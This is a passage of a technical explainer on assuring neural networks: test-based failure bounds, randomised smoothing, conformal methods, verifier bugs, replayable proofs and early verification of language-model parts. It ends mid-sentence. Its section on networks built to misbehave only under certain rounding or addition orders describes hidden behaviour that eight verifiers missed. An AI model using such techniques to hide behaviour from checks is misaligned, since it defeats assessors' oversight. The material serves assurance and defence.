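Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source. The chance that the model passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, this is about 5%, and it is lower for higher failure rates. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

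For a large number of tests n, the limit is about 3/n if none fail, so 300 tests give 1% and 30,000 give 0.01%. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 tests. The size of the network doesn't affect the limit, because the calculation uses only the number of passes and failures.

The same rule shows that testing provides little assurance against the most dangerous failures. Testing alone could demonstrate that an aeroplane meets the European limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours only after about three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need about 820 years to accumulate those hours, and a developer who retrained the model in the meantime would have to restart the test.

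Engineers can shorten this testing, but each method has a limitation. A simulator produces test hours much faster, but the result then applies to the simulated world. Engineers can also use two systems that back each other up. If each fails at most once in about 32,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour at most about once in a billion hours. Testing each system to that level takes roughly 95,000 hours, which is feasible. But two networks trained on similar photographs may well miss the same runway in the same fog, in which case multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail.

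### Randomised smoothing

Passing random tests is poor evidence that a network can withstand an attacker, who picks the worst disturbance instead of a typical one. Randomised smoothing addresses this by building a new model around the original network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the version that most later work uses. The new model makes many copies of the input image and adds random noise to every number in each copy, with each amount drawn separately from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). It then runs the original network on every copy and returns the label that gets the most votes. The noise is far larger than the changes an attacker would make, so a small deliberate change has little effect on the vote.

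The label provably stays the same for every change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(s)

R is a straight-line distance (p = 2), and s is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 84.1% gives 1 and 97.7% gives 2.

The noisy copies of a cat photograph form a cloud centred on the photograph. Suppose 97.7% of the cloud lies in the region where the network answers "cat". An attacker who alters the photograph moves the whole cloud, and succeeds once less than half of it lies in that region. The distance required depends on the region's shape, which is unknown. Cohen and colleagues proved that the attacker can succeed with the smallest move when the region's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. In that case, a share of 97.7% puts the centre two standard deviations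 from the boundary, so the attacker has to move it by 2σ to tie the vote. Any other shape requires a move at least as large. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

The true share is unknown, so the program estimates it from a sample. Suppose it uses σ = 0.5, 100,000 noisy copies and an error probability of 0.001. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the calculation is the same as for a clean test record, with 0.001 in place of 0.05. The share is at least 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or 99.993%. The inverse normal of this is 3.81, and multiplying by σ gives a radius of about 1.9. If only 99,000 copies agree, the lower limit on the share is 98.9% and the radius falls by 40%, to about 1.15. Increasing the sample to a million copies, all with the same label, would raise the radius only to about 2.2.

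### What the radius covers

The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, so a product that runs the original network once on each image to save time has no guarantee. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) mentions a related problem with physics simulations, where users may need the original model's exact answer and so can't replace the model with a smoothed one.

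Each radius also applies to only one input and, like a verifier's proof, doesn't show that the label is correct. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore recommends reading guaranteed accuracy together with ordinary accuracy.

Finally, the sample may be unrepresentative, which can make the calculated radius too large. With an error probability of 0.001, a tester who calculates radii for 1,000 images should expect up to one of them to be too large. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops guarantees that involve no randomness, argues that even this risk makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more runs. But in the example above, where all copies agree, lowering the error probability to one in a billion without extra runs only reduces the radius from 1.9 to 1.77. Keeping the radius at 1.9 would take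 300,000 runs instead of 100,000.

### Cost and accuracy

Even 100,000 runs take a long time for one image. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per photograph from ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 classes. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 14 seconds for 10,000 runs on a small CIFAR-10 picture, using a larger model and a single graphics card. Both are too slow for a car whose camera takes 30 pictures a second.

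The developer can calculate radii for test images in advance and use fewer copies per vote in service. Cohen and colleagues needed only 0.15 seconds for a vote of 100 copies, which gives a label but no radius. When the vote is too close, the model returns no label. This happened for 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause this by pushing an image towards a tie, so the designers have to decide what the car does when it gets no label.

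Several papers from 2026 propose ways to avoid the runs. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the radius in one run. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network near each image with a simpler approximation and samples from that, which is up to 494 times faster on small devices. The method's confidence limit accounts for the sampling, but it doesn't seem to account for the error in the approximation. The method also requires the network's weights, so a customer who can only run the model can't use it.

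Smoothing works with any network in theory, but Lin and colleagues point out that networks trained only on clean images usually do badly on noisy ones. A customer who can't retrain the network can add a denoiser, a separate model that removes most of the noise from each copy before the network classifies it. Sun and colleagues do this on ImageNet with a denoiser of 552 million parameters and a classifier of 305 million, far more than any network in the verifiers' competition has. The table gives the percentage of images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius, based on 10,000 runs per image.

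| Noise (σ) | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 1.0 for every image | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 or 1.0, chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Results have improved since 2019, when the best figures were 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at 1.0. The zero in the top row comes from the sample size. With 10,000 runs and σ = 0.5, the radius can't exceed about 1.6 even if every copy agrees. Stronger noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise. The bottom row shows the paper's method, which picks the noise level to suit each image. It beats an earlier method of this kind at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but a constant σ of 0.5 does slightly better at every radius under 2.0 in the table.

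These radii are small for such large images. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1.0 allows 1,000 pixels to change by 8/255 each. An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 1/255 moves the image a distance of 1.5. At that radius, the best model in the table gives the right label with a guarantee for only about a third of the photographs.

Smoothing can do better against some physical disturbances. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, adapts the noise to the disturbance, for example by randomly varying an image's brightness instead of its individual pixels. He reports a guaranteed accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet for any brightness change of up to 40%. A change of that size would be far outside the pixel-noise radii and is much closer to what a camera encounters outdoors.

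### Conformal methods

Some verification tools use conformal prediction to give a weaker guarantee, about where the output for the next random input will probably fall. The tester draws 999 random inputs from the perturbation set and scores each one, for example by how far the network's output lies from a typical output. If the tester draws one more input in the same way, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked. The chance that it is no higher than the 990th-lowest of the original scores is therefore at least 99%. This holds for any network, as long as the order in which the inputs were drawn carries no information, a condition called exchangeability.

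*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes how to construct a box of probable outputs from samples. One set of samples fixes the box's proportions, and a second set, the calibration set, fixes its size. If the whole box satisfies the specification, the output for the next random input will also satisfy it, with the stated probability. NNV's statistical mode works on this principle. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) extends the idea to systems that change over time. It trains a small ReLU network to approximate the system, uses NNV to calculate which states the network can reach, and uses samples to determine how far the approximation may be off.

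A 99% box leaves up to 1% of the inputs unaccounted for, and a counterexample may be among them. The competition results for SobolBox, which uses samples differently, show that this is a practical problem. Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 wrong results for SobolBox in 2025. Because computers round differently, they also tried a looser rule that accepts counterexamples within a millionth of violating the specification. Under that rule, the count rose to 437 for SobolBox and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN had no wrong results under either rule.

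Conformal calibration can also reduce the computation that smoothing needs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a quick check on a single noisy copy to decide whether to approve an image. The paper sets the check's threshold so that, on average, at most 5% of future images are approved after an attacker has changed their label. On ImageNet, at a radius of only 0.14, full smoothing gave 70% of images a guarantee and took 2,000 runs per image. The quick check approved 56% and took 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. Its measured error rate was 2.29%.

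The 5% is an average over all images, whereas ordinary smoothing limits the error for each image separately. The quick check could meet the target by being right about nearly every car, even if it were wrong about many bicycles. An average may be good enough for sorting photographs, but a system that brakes for cyclists needs a stronger guarantee.

### A certification company adopts the approach

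In October 2026 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, announced a partnership with QuantPi, which sells a platform for testing AI systems without access to their parameters or training data. The platform reports a model's performance with confidence limits. Manufacturers can submit the results in a conformity assessment, the procedure in European product law for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The partners are starting with robots and other industrial machines.

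QuantPi's chief executive, Philipp Adamidis, said that a notified body responsible for machinery, presumably TÜV SÜD itself, had formally recognised the company's evidence. Whatever its legal weight, this recognition gives a manufacturer some practical assurance, before paying for the tests, that the assessor will consider the results. Confidence limits are also a clear improvement on a benchmark score alone, because they show when a conclusion rests on too few tests.

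Both companies sell this service, however, and their announcement gives no sample sizes, failure rates or worked example. They describe QuantPi's quality system as aligned with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, but alignment does not amount to accreditation. They also concede that the environments where such robots work are difficult to model and test in full.

If a warehouse robot detects the person in its path in all of 3,000 tests, its failure rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A robot that meets 1,000 people a day could still miss one of them a day on average.

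### How the guarantee breaks

These calculations hold only if the tests resemble real use and are independent of each other. If a tester takes all 3,000 pictures by day and the robot also works at night, the 0.1% limit does not apply at night. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames are only 100 seconds of video, and if the same person appears throughout, they are closer to one test than to 3,000.

A detector can do well on a representative sample and still have a dangerous weakness. If one person in 100 uses a wheelchair and the detector misses a tenth of them, those misses add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall failure rate. To show that it misses at most 0.1% of wheelchair users, the tester needs about 3,000 tests on wheelchair users without a single miss. Every other group or condition that matters needs its own tests, and someone has to identify it beforehand.

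Repeating the test until the model passes also invalidates the result. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. A developer who tries 20 times, with fresh tests each time, has a 64% chance of passing at least once, and may submit only that result. To keep the total error probability at 5%, the developer must divide it among the attempts. Each of the 20 attempts is then allowed 0.25%, which requires about 6,000 tests without a failure instead of 3,000. Sun and colleagues divide the error probability in the same way. Their model takes two votes on an image, one to choose the noise level and one to choose the label, and they allow each vote half of the total error.

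This correction works only if the assessor knows how many attempts there were. QuantPi's platform generates its results inside the customer's environment, so the assessor would need a log of every run, including failed ones. Fixing the failures and rerunning the same tests also undermines the guarantee, because the developer has by then fitted the model to the tests.

Attackers break the assumption that inputs are drawn at random. If one image in a trillion within the perturbation set gets the wrong label, 3,000 random draws will almost certainly miss it, but projected gradient descent may find it in 20 steps. A failure rate from random tests, or a conformal box, is therefore evidence about how a model handles dirt, weather and worn sensors, if the tests include them, but not about how it handles attacks.

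Smoothing's guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows all the weights, as long as the attacker stays within the radius and cannot predict the noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore require the system to draw fresh noise for every image, after the attacker has chosen the alteration. If a developer fixes the random numbers to make test results reproducible and leaves them fixed in the product, the attacker is attacking an ordinary network, and the guarantee no longer applies.

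## Checking the verifier and the deployed system

A verifier's proof doesn't depend on sampling, but it can fail if the verifier has a bug, its arithmetic rounds a number the wrong way, or the deployed system computes something slightly different from what the verifier analysed. An assessor who reads "proved" in a report has to judge how likely these failures are.

### Bugs in the verifier

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone can run the network on it. When the verifier reports a proof that no violation is possible, the assessor usually sees only the word "unsat" in a log file and cannot tell from the file whether that verdict is wrong.

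The annual competition for verifiers counts a proof as wrong if another tool produces a valid counterexample to the same specification, so a wrong proof goes undetected when no tool finds one. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) describes such a case from 2023. The verifier Marabou reported a proof for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an outside solver that Marabou used.

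SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples that attacks fail to find. The networks are small, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. For each network, the benchmark's makers choose ten random inputs and one random point near the edge of each input's perturbation set. They then train the network towards two conflicting goals. It should give each planted point a wrong label, but only by a small margin, and give the right label to every point that a PGD attack tries. Training only on the newest attack points tends to undo progress on older ones, so the program trains on points from the latest 300 rounds.

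After training, the makers attack each network with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD at 5,000 steps each. They keep a planted counterexample only if all these attacks fail, which left 206 of 260. Zhou and colleagues found, on the two networks where they measured this, that moving each number in a planted point by less than a thousandth was enough, on average, to restore the right label, so an attack has to find a very small region.

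A verifier that reports a proof for any of these 206 instances has a bug. The original benchmark also contains 260 ordinary instances, so that developers can't assume every instance has a counterexample. The version in the 2025 competition omits the ordinary instances, so every instance in it has a counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, and three of them reported false proofs. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported false proofs for all nine instances when they split on hidden units. The network uses average pooling, which slides a small window over the image and outputs the average of the numbers inside it. Both verifiers calculate bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which was correct only if the window moved by exactly its own width each time. Otherwise, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. The library's developers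 have since fixed this. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of the 30 hidden counterexamples on three other networks. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but nobody has found the exact cause.

An assessor who wants to check one verifier's result with another should therefore ask what code the two share. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on these instances because they had the same bug. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool from the 2026 competition, also uses auto_LiRPA, and Ladner and colleagues list Gurobi as a requirement for three of that year's top four tools.

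Passing SoundnessBench is only modest evidence that a verifier is sound, since a tool that always answers "unknown" passes too. PyRAT reported no false proofs, but it proved only 25% of the ordinary instances on networks with one convolutional layer, against 45% for α,β-CROWN, so it had fewer chances to report a false one. The benchmark also tests only the kinds of layer that its networks contain. Without its average-pooling networks, it would have found no false proofs by α,β-CROWN. A developer whose product uses an unusual layer could train a small network with that layer and planted counterexamples, then run the verifier on it.

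### Rounding

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round the rest away. A 32-bit number keeps about seven significant digits. Near 10⁸, the numbers that it can represent are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸, and the order of a sum affects the result:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Each unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products, and the order of addition affects how the sum is rounded. That order depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of images processed at once, so two computers can give slightly different scores for the same image. The difference can change the label only if two scores are almost tied, which is rare in ordinary use but common in attacks and verification, because robustness ends where the top two scores tie.

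In the 2025 competition, the organisers noticed for the first time that some counterexamples violated the specification on the computer that found them but not on the one that checked them. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results both exactly and with a tolerance of one millionth. The table shows how many results the organisers counted as wrong for each tool in the regular track, including counterexamples that were missing or failed the check. A zero means the tool is not in the published list of errors.

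| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and these contradicted proofs accepted under the exact rule. For all five tools whose count went up, the number of accepted proofs fell by the same amount. SobolBox's 437 is less alarming because its developer describes its "proved" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV's statistical method may also account for some of its 19.

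Some of the additional errors may actually be correct proofs. Suppose a specification requires an output below 0.6 and the highest possible output is 0.5999995. The specification holds, but with a tolerance of one millionth, the input that produces 0.5999995 counts as a counterexample, and a tool that correctly proved the specification loses 150 points.

Ladner and colleagues changed the rules in 2026 for this reason. A counterexample now overturns another tool's proof only if its input is within the limits and its output violates the specification, with no tolerance, on a reference computer with fixed software versions. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than one ten-thousandth, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the other tool's proof stands. This makes the scoring repeatable, but it can't settle whether a borderline counterexample is real,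 because the reference computer also rounds.

The 2026 report doesn't explain NeuralSAT's 94 errors or nnenum's 58. Vibecheck, a verifier that a team built with Claude Code, solved 3,108 instances and has no listed errors. Its error record is slightly better than that of α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances and had one error. This is encouraging for AI-written verifiers, but the error count leaves out any false proof that no other tool could refute.

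### Networks that react to the computer

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) designed networks to exploit rounding. They distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier has theoretical soundness if its bounds hold for the network as a mathematical formula, calculated without rounding. It has practical soundness if its bounds hold for every output the deployed program can produce, with that program's rounding and order of addition.

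Careful verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The paper proves that this doesn't guarantee practical soundness when the deployed program may add numbers in a different order from the verifier. A verifier that used exact arithmetic would have the same problem, because the deployed program would still round its results.

To demonstrate this, the researchers took a classifier for handwritten digits and added a hidden unit that calculates

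2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

Some units added to the network compute a value that is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Other added units change the network's labels for one of these values and leave them unchanged for the other. One version of the network labels 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

The outputs of three more networks depend on the order in which numbers are added. The hardest to detect adds 512 ones, then a huge number, then the negative of that number. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the huge number comes first, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the result is 0. The easiest to detect adds 135 numbers, and many orders of addition change the result. On one graphics card with the same software, this network labelled 0.11% of images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% in groups of ten.

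Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, one of the methods used in α,β-CROWN. All eight missed the hidden behaviour in the network that reacts to precision and in the one with 512 ones. They all detected it in the easiest network, and four detected it in the network of intermediate difficulty. Szász and colleagues attribute those four detections to luck, since looser bounds or a different order of addition can happen to include the bad output.

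None of the eight computing set-ups in the experiments triggered the network with 512 ones, so it might never misbehave in practice. The paper argues that a verifier should catch it anyway, because nobody can easily list every order of addition that a complicated computer might use.

### Does this matter if the developer is honest?

An honest developer has no reason to build such a network, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a weight of 16 million that another weight cancels exactly. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the scores very little. If a verifier proves that the correct label's score is always at least 0.01 higher than any other, and rounding in the deployed system never changes the difference between two scores by more than 0.0001, the proof also holds for the deployed system. The usual specification requires only that the correct label score highest,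 but the developer can also require a margin.

Someone still has to find out how far rounding shifts the scores. The developer can run the same images on the verifier's computer and on the product and compare the results, but the largest difference in a test only estimates the largest possible one. Trained networks also give some inputs nearly equal top scores, and rounding can change which is higher. Szász and colleagues mention other researchers who produced adversarial examples just by changing the order of addition.

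The attack is a bigger concern when the people who run the verifier didn't train the network, for example when a car maker buys one from a supplier or starts from weights posted online. Searching the file for very large weights would expose the crudest version of the attack, but an attacker can split a large weight into several smaller ones, as in the easiest of the three order-based networks. An assessor who can't trust the developer therefore needs to know more about the product's arithmetic than one who can.

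Keeping that arithmetic constant would remove most of the problem. If the product always uses the same precision and adds in the same known order, interval bounds computed with the same order and rounding also hold for the product. An aircraft computer with frozen hardware and software could meet this condition, but a cloud service that runs on several kinds of graphics card probably couldn't. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. They don't offer a verifier for either approach, so for now a developer would have to adapt one.

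Even without such a tool, an assessor can ask for records of the processor, software versions, number format and number of images per run for both the verifier's computer and the product. Any difference between the two is a reason to retest, especially if the developer converted the network to a smaller number format after the proof.

### Proofs that another program can replay

An assessor doesn't have to trust a verifier that records its proof in a form a much simpler program can check. For example, the record might prove that the output of the earlier example network, y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), stays below 0.6 for every x from −1 to 1. Let a and b be the outputs of the two hidden units, so that y = a − 2b, and suppose, for contradiction, that some input makes y at least 0.6. The verifier splits the problem at x = 0.

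When x is at most 0, a is 0 and b can't be negative, so y is at most 0. This contradicts the assumption.

When x is at least 0, a equals x. The second unit satisfies b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5, and adding these two conditions gives

2b ≥ x − 0.5

so that

y = x − 2b ≤ 0.5

This is a contradiction too, so no such input exists.

The record needs to contain only the split and, for each case, the number of times to add each condition, called its multiplier. In the second case, both conditions on b have the multiplier 1. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. Finding them can take a lot of searching, but to check the record, a program only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, add up the conditions in each case and see whether the result is impossible.

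These records get very long. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, used a version of Marabou that produces them. Its proofs for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers on average. Many of these lists justified intermediate bounds that Marabou stored but never used.

The paper's program starts from each contradiction, traces which bounds it depends on and deletes the rest. It then looks for remaining bounds that the proof doesn't need. In the small example, the contradiction is that y is both at least 0.6 and at most 0.5, a gap of 0.1. If dropping a bound would raise the upper limit only from 0.5 to 0.55, there would still be a contradiction, so the program could delete that bound.

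Across six benchmarks, the best version of this method made the proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut the checking time by 30% to 88%, but it slowed the verifier by 7% to 20%. An average ACAS Xu proof shrank to about 53,000 lists, and checking it took 8 seconds instead of 66.

Producing a proof still takes a lot of time and memory. The original version of Marabou, given five hours and 16 gigabytes of memory per question, solved 123 of 180 ACAS Xu questions and ran out of memory on the other 57. The improved version solved 140. The verifiers that solved every ACAS Xu question in the 2025 competition, within two minutes each, didn't have to produce proofs, though they also ran on more powerful computers. The ACAS Xu networks are tiny, so this method is still far from producing replayable proofs for large image classifiers.

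Besides using memory, producing proofs requires a verifier to switch off any shortcuts that have no matching proof rule, as Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. One such shortcut replaces the network with a smaller one that merges similar units and widens the bounds to allow for the difference. The researchers propose a two-part proof for this shortcut. One part shows that the smaller network satisfies the specification, and the other shows that its range of outputs includes everything the original can produce. The proof should be shorter because the network is smaller, but they had not yet built or tested the complete method.

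The competition's organisers would like to require proofs eventually. They called this a longer-term goal in 2025 and again in 2026.

Replaying a proof would have exposed the average-pooling bug if the checker described that layer correctly. It wouldn't have exposed the networks whose behavior depends on rounding, because Isac and colleagues' proofs are about networks defined in exact arithmetic. Checking a proof also can't reveal that the specification allows a change 255 times smaller than its author intended. The checker is also a program, and in these experiments it was Marabou's own, so a misunderstanding shared by its developers could affect both the proof and the check.

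### Machine-checked mathematics

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq can help guard against bugs in the checker. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in these programs, and a small core checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Someone could write the checker in such a system and prove that whenever it accepts a record, no counterexample exists. An assessor would then have to trust the definitions in the theorem and the core, which mathematicians and programmers use for many other purposes.

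A proof assistant can also check the mathematics behind a verifier, such as the rule that ReLU(x) never exceeds 0.5x + 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1. This rule takes only a few lines to prove. Proofs like this rule out mistakes in the method but not in the code. In the average-pooling case, the theory was sound but the program applied it to a layer it didn't fit, so a proof of the theory alone would not have prevented the error.

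Matthew Daggitt, in slides hosted by the Topos Institute (2025), calls it infeasible to skip the verifier and prove a network's robustness directly in Lean or Rocq. People prove an ordinary program correct by dividing it into parts with a clear purpose and proving something about each part. A neural network is enormous, and none of its parts has a meaning that a person could state in a theorem.

The slides suggest using proof assistants for the reasoning around the network. For example, an engineer might prove that a car stays in its lane if the steering command is always within certain limits, then use a verifier to show that the network's output stays within them. The theorem about the car is in metres and degrees, while the verifier works with the scaled numbers that enter and leave the network, so combining the two proofs also requires a proof that the conversion is right. The slides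 don't name a tool for that step.

AI could write many of the proofs, because a proof assistant's core checks every step in the same way whether a person or a program wrote it. People still have to read the theorem and the definitions, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem is useless, but this is far less work than reviewing a whole verifier. If Vibecheck produced a replayable proof for each verdict, an assessor could use those verdicts without anyone having to show that its AI-written code is correct.

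The theorem covers only what its definitions describe. If they use exact arithmetic, the result is again about the mathematical network, and if they describe average pooling wrongly, the checker will accept wrong proofs. Definitions that include 32-bit rounding and the order of addition would match the deployed system more closely, but the proofs would be harder, and someone would still have to confirm that the hardware behaves as described.

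### Which tools need qualification

Under a rule of thumb EASA gave in 2026, a developer has to qualify a tool if people rely on its output without a full and independent check, but may not have to if someone does that check.

Under this rule, the same attack program can be classified either way, depending on its result. When it finds a counterexample, anyone can confirm it by running the network on it, so bugs in the program don't matter. When it finds nothing and the developer offers that as evidence of robustness, the assessor is relying on the search. Planted failures can show that the search works on some cases, but they don't verify its result on the real network.

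A verifier that only returns "proved" needs qualification if the developer wants credit for the proof. A second verifier can miss the same bug as the first. Running both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, for example, would not have caught the average-pooling bug. To use a second verifier as an independent check, the developer would have to show that the tools share no code that matters and that the second one doesn't return "unknown" on the hard cases.

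If the verifier writes a replayable proof, a checker can verify its output in full, so the checker needs qualification instead of the verifier. Qualifying the checker should be much easier, because it is small and doesn't have to change every time someone invents a faster search method. A developer could then switch to a new verifier each year without qualifying it, as long as the qualified checker accepts its proofs.

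## Language models and AI agents

No verifier seems to have proved anything about the answers of a full-size language model, so a qualified checker would have no proof to check. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can send an email or delete a file. Guarantees do exist for some smaller parts of these systems.

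### Why the methods for images don't carry over

A change of 1/255 in a photograph's pixel values is too small to see, but text has no natural equivalent of this limit on the size of a change (epsilon), because the number of words changed doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" into "this medicine is safe for children" adds only one word but reverses the meaning. "Am I speaking with a person?" and "Aren't you a chatbot?" share only the word "a" but mean the same thing.

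Specifying which answers are acceptable is also hard. An image classifier has to keep the same label, but a language model can give many good replies to one question. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that formal verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because nobody can write them as formulas. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that if a developer applies a classifier's guarantee to each token, replacing "You" at the start of a reply with any other word counts as a failure, just like changing 2.2 g to 2.3 g. Each token also influences all the later ones. The paper, which is about tampering with training data, instead guarantees that particular harmful outputs won't appear, so someone has to specify which outputs are harmful.

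A verifier cannot try every text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. Image verifiers avoid this by working with limits on each pixel's value. A set of texts needs a similarly compact description, such as a fixed sentence with a list of allowed words in one position.

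Language models are also far too large for current verifiers. The largest transformer in the scaling tests of *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has 265,000 parameters and took about 54 seconds per input to verify. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model by current standards, has roughly 11,000 times as many parameters.

Softmax attention, the step that sets how much each token counts in a transformer, is part of what makes language models hard to verify. It gives every token a positive weight and takes a weighted average. Suppose the correct label's lead is the weighted average of −1, 0 and 2, the values from three tokens, and each weight can be anything from 1 to 3. A verifier that bounds each token's share of the total weight separately allows the first token up to 3/5 and the third as little as 1/7, which gives a lower bound of about −0.31 on the lead. These two extremes can't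 occur together, because the first requires the middle token's weight to be 1 and the second requires it to be 3. The true minimum is −0.2, with weights 3, 1 and 1.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the exact minimum is always reached by giving the highest weights to the tokens with the lowest contributions and the lowest weights to the rest, so a verifier has to try only 50 combinations for 49 tokens. On small models that tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with an epsilon of 0.03, this raised the share of correctly classified images that could be proved robust from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, the share rose from 0.1% to only 1.2%. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightens the bounds on products inside models that judge the sentiment of text, because loose bounds had caused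 frequent false alarms.

Splitting a verifier's work across more hardware saves some memory, but far less than a factor of 11,000. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) tests two ways to do this with two graphics cards. One method halved the memory that each card needed but made the bounds much looser on deeper networks. The other reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds.

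### Recognising a question

Kaulen and colleagues mention that EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when a user asks. A developer could put a small classifier in front of the language model to recognise this question and trigger a fixed answer. The safeNLP benchmark in the verifiers' competition contains two such classifiers, one for this question and one for medical queries.

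The benchmark's designers build each perturbation set from variants of one sentence, which they generate by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers (30 in safeNLP) meant to represent its meaning. The perturbation set is the smallest box that contains all the variants' embeddings, and the verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier gives every point in it the right label. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved the problem for all 1,080 boxes in the benchmark.

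A proof means that the filter will recognise a user's question if the question's 30 numbers fall inside the box. The developer can't know whether they do until someone types the question, and by then running the classifier gives the answer. The proof is therefore useful only for predicting how the filter will treat wordings that nobody has tried, and its value depends on how many of them fall inside the boxes.

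Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, explain that usually only a tiny fraction of the points in a verified region correspond to any sentence. Smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer new sentences. Boxes drawn around rephrasings were easier to verify and contained more new sentences than regions of a fixed size around one sentence, partly because their shape fitted the sentences better.

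A box can also contain embeddings of sentences with a different meaning. The language model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If that sentence's embedding is in the box, the proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify it. A counterexample, meanwhile, may be a list of 30 numbers that isn't the embedding of any sentence. None of these proofs covers Sentence-BERT or anything the chatbot writes.

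### Inserted, deleted and replaced words

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee about the words themselves. The program deletes tokens at random from many copies of a text, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Suppose it deletes each token with a probability of 90%, and 97% of the copies of an email get the label "spam". If the spammer inserts one token, the program deletes it again in 90% of the copies, and those copies look just like copies of the original email. At least 0.9 × 97% = 87% of the vote is therefore still "spam". With six inserted tokens, the share is at least

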